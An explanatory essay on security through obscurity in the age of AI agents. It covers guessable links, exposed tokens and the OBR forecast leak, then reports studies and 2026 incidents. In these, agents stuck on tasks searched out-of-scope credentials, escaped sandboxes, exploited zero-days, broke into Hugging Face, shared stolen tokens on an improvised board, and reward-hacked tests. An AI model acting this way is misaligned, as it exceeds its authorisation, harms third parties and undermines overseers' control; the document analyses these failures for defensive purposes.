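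Searching places in order of probability divided by effort is only approximately the best strategy when looking in one place changes the effort of looking in the next. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026) uses this rule to guide robots searching for household objects, but calls it a rule of thumb because the effort of the next look depends on where the robot is standing. For an agent, the bigger effect is on the probabilities. A deployment guide can make one file far more likely than the other 9,999 to contain the token, so a good searcher reads the guide first, although the simple rule would put it last because the guide itself can't contain the token.

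The most important exception is that a defender can sometimes limit or notice the looks. Marlow can't do either once an outsider has a copy of the repository, but it can when someone guesses the address of the administration page, because every guess is a request to Marlow's server. If the server accepted only ten wrong guesses a minute in total, trying 5 million paths would take nearly a year, however cheap the agent was. An unguessable link is safe from guessing even without such a limit. Detection can also raise the attacker's costs. If one look in 10,000 sets off an alarm that costs the attacker $1,000 in lost accounts and equipment, the average look becomes ten cents more expensive, which is 50 times what the agent pays to read a file. Lin and colleagues' results leave out these effects because the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions that they would normally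 have blocked.

### Scripts could already search everything

Long before there were agents, programs could search exhaustively with little effort, so it isn't obvious what an agent adds. The professionals in the university test began with standard scanners, including one that tries long lists of likely web paths. Other tools search files for anything that looks like a password or key.

A language model may add very little to the risk that someone finds Marlow's cloud token. Many cloud providers issue tokens in a recognisable format, and a scanner that knows the format would find the one in `deploy_old.sh` faster and with less computation than any language model. The token was already poorly hidden from anyone who had the repository and such a scanner.

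Scanning took little effort, but someone still had to go through the results. One of the professionals noted a vulnerable directory server during the test and never went back to it, although other participants reported the same server. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately started a helper to investigate while the main search continued. It also made mistakes that a person would not have made, such as reporting successful logins because the server returned "200 OK" when it was sending ARTEMIS back to the login page. In the stronger version of ARTEMIS, 82 percent of the reported findings were valid, while most of the professionals reported only valid findings.

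Agents can also find things that have no fixed format. Carlini and colleagues compared language models with a conventional scanning tool on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. The tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70 percent of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95 percent correct. The tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, so each additional password cost about 20 to 35 cents. Carlini and colleagues caution that people emailed passwords much more often when these emails were written, so the comparison between the methods is more informative than the totals.

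The gap was wider where the scanner's patterns didn't fit. Carlini and colleagues translated a sample of the emails into other languages. In Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the scanner found only 21 passwords, while the language model's count changed by no more than 6 percent in any language. They also tested scanned government files about the Kennedy assassination, some of them handwritten. The language model correctly identified 708 social security numbers, while standard text-recognition software followed by a scanning tool found 142. A password in a screenshot on a wiki is fairly well hidden from a text search, but not from a model that reads images.

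Some secrets are spread across several documents. If one Marlow email says that the password is "the usual one plus Anna's birthday", a scanner has nothing to match, but an agent could take the usual password from an old message and the birthday from the office calendar. Carlini and colleagues showed that a model could make this kind of connection. They gave it all the emails of each Enron employee and asked who the people in them were, and it correctly worked out that one trader was having an affair with a colleague. Only the most capable model they tried could do this reliably, and running it on the full collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

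Practical obscurity depended on searching being slow, and so does the privacy of people who post online under a made-up name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to each other or to real people at scale, often where older methods had no structured data to work with. The attack needs only publicly available models. Its steps are summarising, searching and ranking, and because each looks harmless on its own, the researchers doubt that AI companies could detect and block the attack.

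## How do unlisted pages and odd addresses come to be found?

A searcher can find a hidden web page by guessing its address or by finding the address written down somewhere. Guessing works when the address follows a pattern, such as a common name, a date or the next number in a series. Even an address with no pattern can be found if it ends up in the code of other pages, old versions of files, public logs or chat messages. Neither method needs AI, and in several well-documented cases people or simple scripts found the pages.

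Both methods succeed only if the server then sends the page to anyone who asks. Security engineers call this weakness forced browsing. MITRE's *CWE-425* describes it as a web application that "does not adequately enforce appropriate authorization" on all its restricted addresses, scripts or files. Developers often assume that visitors can reach a page only by the intended route. Suppose Marlow Freight put a login form in front of its administration page, but only the form checked the password. A visitor could skip the form by typing `/heron-42/` directly. MITRE's remedy is access control on every restricted page. Its real examples include a document-sharing tool that left hidden folders out of its listings but still sent their files to anyone who requested them by address.

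### Guessing a name that follows a pattern

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes an economic forecast with each Budget. The forecast reveals the government's tax and spending plans, so it has to stay secret until the chancellor finishes speaking. On November 26, 2025, about an hour before the speech, a web developer uploaded it to the OBR's site as `OBR_Economic_and_fiscal_outlook_November_2025.pdf`. No page linked to it, but the magazine Holyrood reported that anyone could open it by changing "March" to "November" in the address of the March forecast.

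The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, examined the server logs. Its report, *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), counts 534 failed requests for the file at its new web address before the upload, starting at 15:22 on November 25, the day before the Budget. Four internet addresses at a single provider sent 520 of them, all with the same unusual browser description. These requests arrived every 60 to 90 seconds, with two breaks of several hours, and the NCSC considers it highly likely that a program sent them. At 11:35:17 on Budget day, one of the four addresses received the first full copy.

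Reuters published its first figures at 11:41, when the logs showed only 13 downloads. Other journalists then guessed the address too, including some at the BBC (2025). By the time the developer renamed the file at 12:07, people and programs had downloaded it in full more than 20,000 times. A service that keeps copies of the site around the world still served another 1,869 downloads over the next four hours. The OBR's first investigation had counted 43 downloads because it didn't have that service's logs. The NCSC counted at least 24,701.

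The program that got the first copy needed only one good guess, which it repeated once a minute for about ten hours, not counting breaks. A limit of ten wrong guesses a minute would protect Marlow's administration page for a while, but it wouldn't have stopped this program. The logs cover only requests for the correct name, so they don't show how many wrong names people tried. The name of Marlow's unpublished report, `results-2026.pdf`, is just as easy to predict, and the file will be on the server for three days.

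The OBR relied on obscurity without meaning to. According to the investigation quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, staff knew that the address was guessable but assumed that WordPress, the software behind the website, would block anyone who tried it early. WordPress can hide scheduled content from visitors who aren't logged in. But the OBR's site also used an add-on called Download Monitor, and someone had switched on an option that lets readers view PDFs in their browser. The add-on's documentation warns that this option exposes the file's real address and lets users bypass the add-on. The forecast's only remaining protection was therefore a predictable name.

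The NCSC found no evidence of a hostile attack or of help from inside the OBR. But it found that 16 requests had opened the March 2025 forecast early, and it couldn't rule out earlier cases because the logs no longer existed. It recommended publishing future forecasts on GOV.UK, the government's main website, which has scheduled publication built in. The OBR (2026) has since adopted interim arrangements that use both GOV.UK and its own site.

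### Guessing a link that looks random

A random-looking link can also be guessed if it is too short. Link shorteners such as bit.ly replace a long address with a short one that ends in a few random-looking characters. If there are six characters, and each can be any of 62 digits and small or capital letters, there are 62<sup>6</sup>, or about 57 billion, possible links. If 10 million of them are in use, about one random guess in 5,700 will find one.

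In *Gone in Six Characters*, Georgiev and Shmatikov (2016) used 189 machines to try 100 million random six-character endings for bit.ly links, and found that 42 percent were in use. About 19,500 of the links pointed to files or folders in OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage service.

One link often exposed much more than one file. The long address behind each short link contained an account number and, in many cases, an access key. Georgiev and Shmatikov could keep those two parts, delete the rest, and open a page that led to everything the owner had shared under the same key. Starting from 2,130 working OneDrive links, they found 227,276 files, about nine in ten of them photos or other media. They recorded file names but didn't look at the contents. About 7 percent of the accounts had a folder that anyone could write to, so an attacker could have planted malicious files that OneDrive would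 copy to the owner's computers.

The researchers also scanned shortened Google Maps links, which then ended in only five characters. Some led to driving directions between people's homes and places such as cancer clinics and prisons. The researchers used one set of directions to a Planned Parenthood clinic to work out the full name, age and address of the young woman who had shared it.

Finding one particular six-character bit.ly link takes 28 billion guesses on average. At the speed bit.ly allowed over long periods, about 2.6 guesses a second per machine, 189 machines would need nearly two years. But a scanner looking for anything useful got a hit every two or three guesses, and hits become more frequent as more people use a service. Georgiev and Shmatikov estimated that trying every possible bit.ly link would cost about $36,700 at the cloud prices of the time.

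Longer links solve the problem, though finding *any* link remains far easier than finding a particular one. The table assumes a billion guesses a second, which is far more than a web service would answer.

| Random part of the link | Possible links | Average time to find one particular link | Average time to find any of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 characters | 5.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 28 seconds | 6 millionths of a second |
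| 10 characters | 8.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 13 years | 84 seconds |
| 12 characters | 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 51,000 years | 4 days |
| 128 random bits (22 characters) | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> years | 10<sup>15</sup> years |

Georgiev and Shmatikov recommended that short links use at least ten characters. With the same number of links in use, a scanner of bit.ly would have needed 35 million guesses to find each working link, or about five months' work for one machine at 2.6 guesses a second. That is enough to discourage casual scanning, but a 128-bit link resists guessing even when the server responds quickly.

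Within six days of the warning, Google had lengthened new Maps links to 11 or 12 characters. Microsoft replied that sharing files through short links "appears by design". It removed the option in March 2016 but said the research had not influenced the decision. The old short links kept working.

The OneDrive links failed in much the same way as Marlow's cloud token. The long address contained a key that was hard to guess, but anyone who guessed the short link's six characters got the key. Tennison therefore advises against shortening an unguessable link with a service whose links are easier to scan.

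### Following traces

Website owners sometimes publish the addresses they want to hide. They use a file called `robots.txt`, which is always at the same place on a site, to ask crawlers (programs that collect pages for search engines and other services) to stay away from certain paths. Martijn Koster devised the system in 1994. The current standard, *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, says that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and that listing a path makes it discoverable. If Marlow listed `/heron-42/` to keep its administration page out of search results, a visitor could read the address there instead of trying up to 5 million paths. Marlow could reveal less by listing only `/h`, since a rule covers every path that starts with the characters given. But the rule would still only be a request, and *RFC 9309* recommends a real access check instead.

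**Page and program code** often contains addresses that users don't normally see, such as those from which a page loads images and data. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in an update of Claude Code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage containing nearly 2,000 files of the program's source code. Within hours, there were copies across GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic said that the release exposed no customer data or credentials.

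**Version history** preserves addresses after their owners delete them. Code repositories normally keep earlier versions of each file, and so do many wikis and document editors. If a Marlow developer removes `/heron-42/` from a settings file, anyone who can read the repository's history can still find it in an earlier version.

**Certificate logs** reveal the names of servers. A website needs a certificate to prove its identity to browsers, and browsers now require proof that each certificate has been recorded in public logs, so that fraudulent ones can be caught. If Marlow moved its administration page to a server called `heron42.marlow.example` and got a certificate for that name, the name would become public. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on these logs, notes that attackers can watch them for new servers instead of scanning the internet blindly, and that the logs can also reveal business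 relationships and unreleased products. But certificates don't list the paths of individual pages, so the logs wouldn't reveal `/heron-42/`. A certificate that covers every name under `marlow.example` wouldn't list the server's name either.

**Archives and link scanners** collect full addresses. People submit suspicious links to security services for checking, and some of these services publish what they receive. *The Silent Spill* (2026) gathered about 6.1 million addresses from public scanning services and web archives and flagged 12,331 of them, about one in 500, as potential exposures. The flagged addresses included 26 password-reset links that still worked, each of which could let a stranger take over an account. The study also found 83 keys that programs use to identify themselves to online services.

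**Messages** also spread addresses. When someone pastes a link into a chat, the chat program often fetches the page to make a preview. Before the chancellor finished speaking in November, the OBR's logs recorded 298 requests from WhatsApp and 35 from Microsoft Teams. Three of the 16 early requests for the March forecast also came from WhatsApp previews, so the NCSC infers that someone sent the link in three separate messages.

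Many searches combine traces with guessing. Replacing the month in the address of the March forecast, for example, was a guess based on a trace. Guessing usually leaves failed requests in the server's logs, which a defender can watch for. The OBR's 534 failed requests could have served as a warning if anyone had been watching. But someone who has read the address in a chat message makes a single successful request, which looks much like a colleague's.

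### When the server lists its files

The files in Anthropic's other leak of March 2026 took even less searching to find. The company kept the images, drafts and documents for its website in a content management system that allowed access without requiring a login. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that anyone with some technical knowledge could query the system for a list of its files. Close to 3,000 of them had never appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages.

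Most of the exposed files were unused banners, logos and similar leftovers, but the store also held a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet disclosed, and a document about a private retreat for European chief executives. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the system made every upload public unless the user changed a setting, and typically gave it a public web address. Two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, separately found the material. After *Fortune* magazine alerted Anthropic, the company closed the store to public searches. It blamed "human error" in the configuration and said its AI tools were not involved.

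Nolan argues that AI coding tools make such discoveries easier because they can write programs that crawl a site and spot patterns in its file names. This is plausible, but Nolan doesn't report that either researcher used such a tool. Longer file names would not have protected the drafts from someone who could get the system to list them.

### Why an unguessable link still leaks

Suppose Marlow replaces `/heron-42/` with 22 random characters and still doesn't add a login. Nobody will guess the new address, but staff won't remember it, so they will put it in the welcome guide, a chat message and perhaps a script that checks whether the page is working. An agent that can read any of these doesn't have to guess the address, however long it is. Kerckhoffs wanted a key that officers could remember without notes, and a secure link can hardly ever meet that requirement.

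Ordinary software also copies links to places where their owners wouldn't think to look. Tennison gives several examples. If a page contains an image from another website, the browser may tell that website the page's address. Some browsers send the addresses people visit to a central server to check for fraudulent sites. If someone pastes a link into the address bar with a stray space, the browser may treat it as a search query and send it to a search engine. Crawlers can pick up addresses from any of these sources, and the supposedly private page may then appear in search results. Georgiev and Shmatikov mention that Google indexed links Uber customers had used to share their arrival times, which exposed exact street addresses. Uber then made the links expire after 48 hours.

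An agent may use such a link without seeing any sign, like a login form, that the page is restricted. Tennison points out that a browser has no built-in way to tell a secret link from an ordinary one, and an agent's tool for fetching web pages generally doesn't either. To an agent looking for shipping data, the random address in Marlow's welcome guide is just another link that might be useful. If the agent then includes the address in a report or a support ticket, it creates another trace.

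Opening a link can also do damage if the link performs an action. Tennison advises developers to make sure that simply opening a link doesn't, for example, delete anything. Suppose Marlow emails customers a link that cancels a shipment as soon as someone opens it. A customer's agent could cancel the shipment while checking links in the inbox, and so could a program that makes previews. A confirmation page would prevent most such accidents, but it wouldn't stop someone who wanted to cancel the shipment.

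Marlow could limit the damage from leaks by giving each recipient a different link, so it could cancel one without locking everyone else out. It could also make the links expire, like the password-reset link Tennison describes, which works for only 15 minutes. An agent searching last year's email would find only expired links, but an agent that reads new messages as they arrive could still use a link before it expired.

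## Why do agents keep searching when they are stuck, and can instructions or training stop them?

When the cloud provider refused the Marlow agent's change to the live website, the agent could have stopped and said it was blocked. Instead, it searched the repository and found the old token. Developers can make stopping more likely by changing a model's training or instructions. Both help a good deal, but agents still take steps they shouldn't often enough to matter to anyone who runs many of them.

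### How training can reward a wide search

Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that rewarding only the final state leaves the steps in between unconstrained. An attempt that copies the answer scores as well as one that works it out. Copying the answer is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

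Broken tasks, which have no honest solution, make the problem worse. Suppose a model attempts each task 100 times, scoring 1 for finishing and 0 for failing, and training compares each score with the average for that task. If the model finishes an ordinary task honestly 60 times, each success scores 0.4 above average, so training strengthens honest work. On a broken task, the model fails 98 times and twice finds a forgotten copy of the answer elsewhere on the machine. Those two attempts score 0.98 above average, so finding the copy is the only behaviour that training strengthens on this task. An attempt that ends with an accurate report that the task is impossible scores 0, like any other failure.

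OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes several broken tasks. On May 8, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access, so OpenAI had accidentally set it an impossible task. The agent kept trying for a long time. It tried unsuccessfully to trick the internal service that supplies software packages, one of the few tools it could reach, into fetching outside material. Four days later, an agent that couldn't reach a protein database file left a note for other agents on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

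Some of these searches succeeded. One agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent explored its whole environment and discovered that its browser had administrator rights. It used them to take full control of the machine and then changed the time. Another agent had to recreate a software library that it could only test from outside. It found a way to write files to where OpenAI kept the original, gained access to the original, and copied it exactly. Both agents received a positive score.

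OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to catch them all in very large training runs. When it later reviewed its models' written reasoning, it found that out-of-bounds probing had become more common during one of the training runs for the model that caused most of the trouble in July. The probing was especially common when the agent lacked tools or internet access it expected.

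Developers can't punish all searching, because users often want it. An engineer who looks up how somebody else fixed the same bug is doing the job well. According to OpenAI, most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in version history, which is hard to distinguish from a useful shortcut.

### The tasks that no model had solved

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to attack a program through one specified flaw. Some agents left their sandboxes, exchanged notes on a message board they had improvised inside the package service, and broke into Hugging Face.

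No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. According to OpenAI, these tasks were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Participation in the board also rose with reasoning effort, which is roughly how much text a model may produce while working on a task. OpenAI had allowed some of the agents far more reasoning effort than its customers can get.

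These figures fit the idea that being stuck leads to searching, but they don't prove it. An agent that solves its task has no reason to ask for help, so unsolved tasks would dominate the board even if every agent probed its sandbox equally often. Longer runs also give agents more chances to find things, so participation would rise with reasoning effort even if agents behaved the same from hour to hour. The rise in probing during training comes from one run, and changes in the task mix or in how openly the model wrote about probing could explain some of it.

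A task that no model has solved also isn't necessarily impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or some of the recorded solutions didn't use the specified flaw.

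The order of events in individual runs is better evidence. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read them. The agent that started the main board noticed early on that it could create folders in the package service. It did not use a folder name to ask for help until seven hours later, after it had worked out that no attack through the flawed part of the program could succeed because the program threw away that part's output.

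Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but very few stopped for that reason. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The statistics on unsolved tasks can't separate the effect of having an impossible task from the effect of seeing peers attack. An agent with an impossible task might have behaved differently if it hadn't come across hundreds of others already at work.

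### Experiments on being stuck

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied agents working alone. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 programming tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. They worked in a sandbox with no internet access, and Gui had removed every trace of the official fixes from it.

The models usually began with an honest attempt. When it stalled, nearly all of them searched the project's version history for a later fix, then the raw storage beneath that history, and finally the rest of the disk. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was stuck on a timing bug in Linux. It looked for other copies of the kernel's source code, checked whether the repository's origin held later versions, listed stored changes that no branch pointed to, tried to contact kernel.org, and searched the system's package folders. It settled on its own plan only after these searches.

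No model searched like this on two of the easiest tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label to an image format. But Gui measured difficulty by how much a task's score varied between attempts, which identifies tasks at the edge of a model's ability rather than hopeless ones. Looking for an existing fix is also normal engineering, and the instructions, as Gui describes them, didn't forbid it.

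Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. The models did behave differently from one another with identical tools and instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly searched, except to check installed packages on a task that called for it. But Gui didn't train a model to test this explanation.

In research published in September 2026, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack around a task that agents couldn't complete honestly. Eight of its production models never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking attacked it in 38 percent of runs. This is the clearest evidence that rewarding shortcuts in training can lead to break-ins later, although Anthropic made the simulation's exploits easy on purpose.

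Some evidence also comes from inside the models. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories, none of them about cheating, to find a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. In three fairly small models, the pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, it also grew stronger in the turns before the model cheated. Reducing it moderately in one model, Qwen3.6-27B, made cheating less common, so the pattern probably contributes to cheating in that model. Reducing it further caused the model to treat failing tests as passed. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was no stronger in runs where the model cheated than in runs where it failed without cheating.

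Agents can take shortcuts even when they aren't stuck. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents worked on machine-learning tasks that contained an optional shortcut, and 57.1 percent of the runs counted as reward hacking. Making every task solvable would therefore remove only one cause of this behavior.

### Training agents to stop

Flawed training tasks may be one reason agents keep searching, so better tasks might teach them to stop. Anthropic deliberately makes some training tasks impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle.

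Anthropic trained one version of Claude Mythos 5 with early tasks of this kind and another without them. It also penalised the second version for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained Mythos 5 a wider range of such training and rated how strongly the model distorted evidence to justify continuing, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. The rating measures the model's excuses, not how often it searches, but those excuses had accompanied some of its worst behaviour.

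Anthropic also compared eight models in two simulated settings. One was a capture-the-flag exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted an action as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. The other setting was ordinary software work that the model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

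| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox, software work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, but worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, and the other models show no steady improvement. In the software work, which is closer to Marlow's problem, the newer models clearly tried to leave the sandbox less often.

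The absolute numbers are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the program that ran these simulations tried to bring out bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. That is only partly reassuring, since Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was simulated.

The gains from training may shrink as tasks get harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that the usual training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution.

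### Telling agents to stop

General reminders have had little effect. In *BAITBENCH*, instructions that stressed valid results lowered the rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. The more specific ExploitGym instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and said any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that agents discussed this rule at length and tried very hard to get around it.

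Other agents have obeyed a specific rule almost perfectly. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash software to repair, with one test that contradicted the correct repair. An agent could pass only by editing the test, which the instructions forbade. No agent edited it in the 150 valid runs without a claim of permission, even after hearing that another agent had done so. When a forged message said that somebody had authorised the edit, agents made it in 3 of 52 runs.

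Zhang took the tasks from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), where leading models had often cheated and stronger ones had generally cheated more. Newer training may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, as may the fact that Zhang's agents could ask a question, refer the problem to a person or stop. But Zhang's study used only seven tasks and ended each run after 50 turns, whereas some of OpenAI's agents ran for days. A rule against using one named file is also simpler to follow than a rule to stay within scope while exploring a network.

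Clear information about authorisation can make a stuck agent much less likely to act against a real target. In one misconfigured hacking exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 actions on a fictional company without finding the flag when it came across a real company with almost the same name. Anthropic restarted the model from points in that run, with and without small changes to what it had seen. Without changes, it acted against the real company's site about 69 percent of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was years old barely changed the rate, to 67 percent. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut it to 23 percent, and nearly all of that activity was just reading. After a firmer note in the user's message, the model left the site alone every time.

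Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It questioned this in only 1.5 percent of the replays. This suggests that Marlow might benefit from adding a line at the top of `deploy_old.sh` saying "not for use by agents". But Marlow would have to find the script first, and it could then cancel the token instead.

Instructions also become less effective as the agent works. Anthropic replayed a transcript from points where Mythos 5 was close to a harmful action, after inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55 percent when there was one turn in between, and in 40 percent when there were three. A rule that an agent reads at the start of a day's work may be hundreds of turns old by the time it applies.

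Giving the agent a way to quit helps. Anthropic replayed a case in which an internal research model had lost its target because the machine shut down automatically, but added instructions offering a command to end the task if the environment had failed, with no penalty if the model gave a valid reason. The model quit in every replay within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When the replays started later, with the model already debating whether the internet around it was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40 percent of them. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

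OpenAI reports the largest improvement. After the July incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, instead of short research instructions. The product instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed. OpenAI also gives no absolute rates, so the reduced rate may still be a problem.

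### When the scope is explicit and people are watching

The strongest evidence against relying on instructions comes from *Beyond Automation* (November 2026), a study of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave 40 testers eight hours to attack identical practice networks with the same authorised scope. Half could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model that had searched so widely for the Linux fix, and the other half had no AI help.

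The 20 testers with AI found an average of 15.3 valid weaknesses, compared with 5.6 for the 20 without. But 15 of those with AI went outside the scope at least once, compared with two of those without. The group with AI made 505 out-of-scope attempts in total, and the other group made eight. Some increase was likely because someone with an agent can do more in eight hours, but out-of-scope attempts rose 63-fold while weaknesses found rose less than threefold. Four people made most of the out-of-scope attempts. When Yu and colleagues excluded these four and the testers matched with them, 11 of the remaining 16 with AI had still gone out of scope, compared with two of the 16 without.

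All 20 had told the agent from the start what it was allowed to test. One of them asked it to check the connection to two authorised parts of the network. The agent discovered a third part, outside the scope, and tested that too. In another case, the agent suggested an out-of-scope network as a possible next step, and the tester chose it from the options. The agent later recognised that the network was missing from the original scope but carried on, treating the tester's choice as permission. A third agent explicitly refused to leave the scope, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in the same run.

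Testers sometimes prevented out-of-scope attempts. One told the agent not to touch the out-of-scope targets it had found, and it obeyed. When Yu and colleagues ran the agent once without a person, it made 73 out-of-scope attempts, exceeding the totals of 16 of the 20 testers who used AI. Supervision probably helps, but one instruction can set off a long series of actions that nobody checks individually.

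The experiment used only one model, so it can't show how often the latest Claude or GPT models would leave the scope. But the testers' experience is consistent with Anthropic's finding about fading reminders. In a survey that accompanied the experiment, 60 people said they mainly give the agent a whole goal and supervise while it works. Of these, 26 reported scope or safety problems, the most common complaint. One explained that limits can disappear when the software compresses a long conversation to save space. Yu and colleagues conclude that the system should enforce the scope itself, for example by blocking network access. Thaman's results support this, since simple changes to the test environment cut exploits by 87.7 percent without making agents less successful at their tasks.

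### What a lower rate is worth

Suppose Marlow gives its agents 200 tasks a day, one in 50 gets blocked, and a blocked agent uses a credential from outside its scope 40 percent of the time. With four blocked tasks a day, agents would use out-of-scope credentials about 11 times a week. If better training cut the rate from 40 percent to 3 percent, this would happen about once every eight days.

The improvement is valuable if every case takes Marlow about the same effort to deal with, such as an hour spent checking what the agent changed. It is much less valuable if Marlow's safety depends on no agent ever using the token in `deploy_old.sh`. To keep the chance of any such case in a year below 5 percent, an agent could use an outside credential no more than about once in every 28,000 times it is blocked, a rate more than 800 times lower than 3 percent.

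A test of ordinary size could not confirm such a low rate. Zhang's 150 runs without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2 percent, even if the runs were fully independent. Large-scale monitoring can detect much rarer behaviour. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.01 percent of the model outputs it monitored contained unwanted actions aimed at finishing the user's task. At that rate, a million outputs could still include up to 100 with such actions.

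A rate per run also understates the risk if agents can share what they find. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 that took part in the message board. One of these found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

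## What did agents find when they reached systems outside their tests?

The Hugging Face credentials that an agent posted for the other agents in July came from a dataset that anyone could download. Several other incidents in 2026 involved something left exposed, such as a password in a file, a debugging page or a signing key in a shared cache. But some of the systems had no login, and in others the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, so the incidents need to be sorted before they can be used as evidence about obscurity.

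### Tokens that anyone could read

OpenAI's agents began using strangers' tokens in May, starting with the agent that needed a protein database file. On May 26, according to OpenAI, agents in another project found six exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. The agents used the tokens to create a repository and run a small program on the site that relayed web requests. They also applied for access to two restricted datasets, as a person normally would.

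The July break-in grew out of the ExploitGym hacking test. Agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, but their sandboxes had no direct internet access. They could reach the internal package service through a login that OpenAI had given to all of them. It let them save files as well as fetch them, which was enough to set up the first message board. On June 26, agents used the shared login to gain administrator rights through a *zero-day*, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it.

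OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the service crashed on July 4, they found an administrator account that no person had created. They rebuilt the service and withdrew the shared login, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. By July 8 agents had reached the internet again, and they then exploited another zero-day in the same service.

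Agents soon found an application for CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws, that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without a login. They took control of the customer's container and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. In a public archive of pasted text, agents also found credentials for a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They used that account for four days to store tools and stolen credentials.

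On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. It confirmed that they allowed changes as well as reading, and posted them on the message board. The tokens belonged to ordinary users, so they didn't give access to Hugging Face's internal systems. But they allowed agents to publish datasets, which Hugging Face's servers process automatically. About 19 hours after the discovery, an agent used a specially made dataset to exploit a flaw in those servers and obtain some of their credentials.

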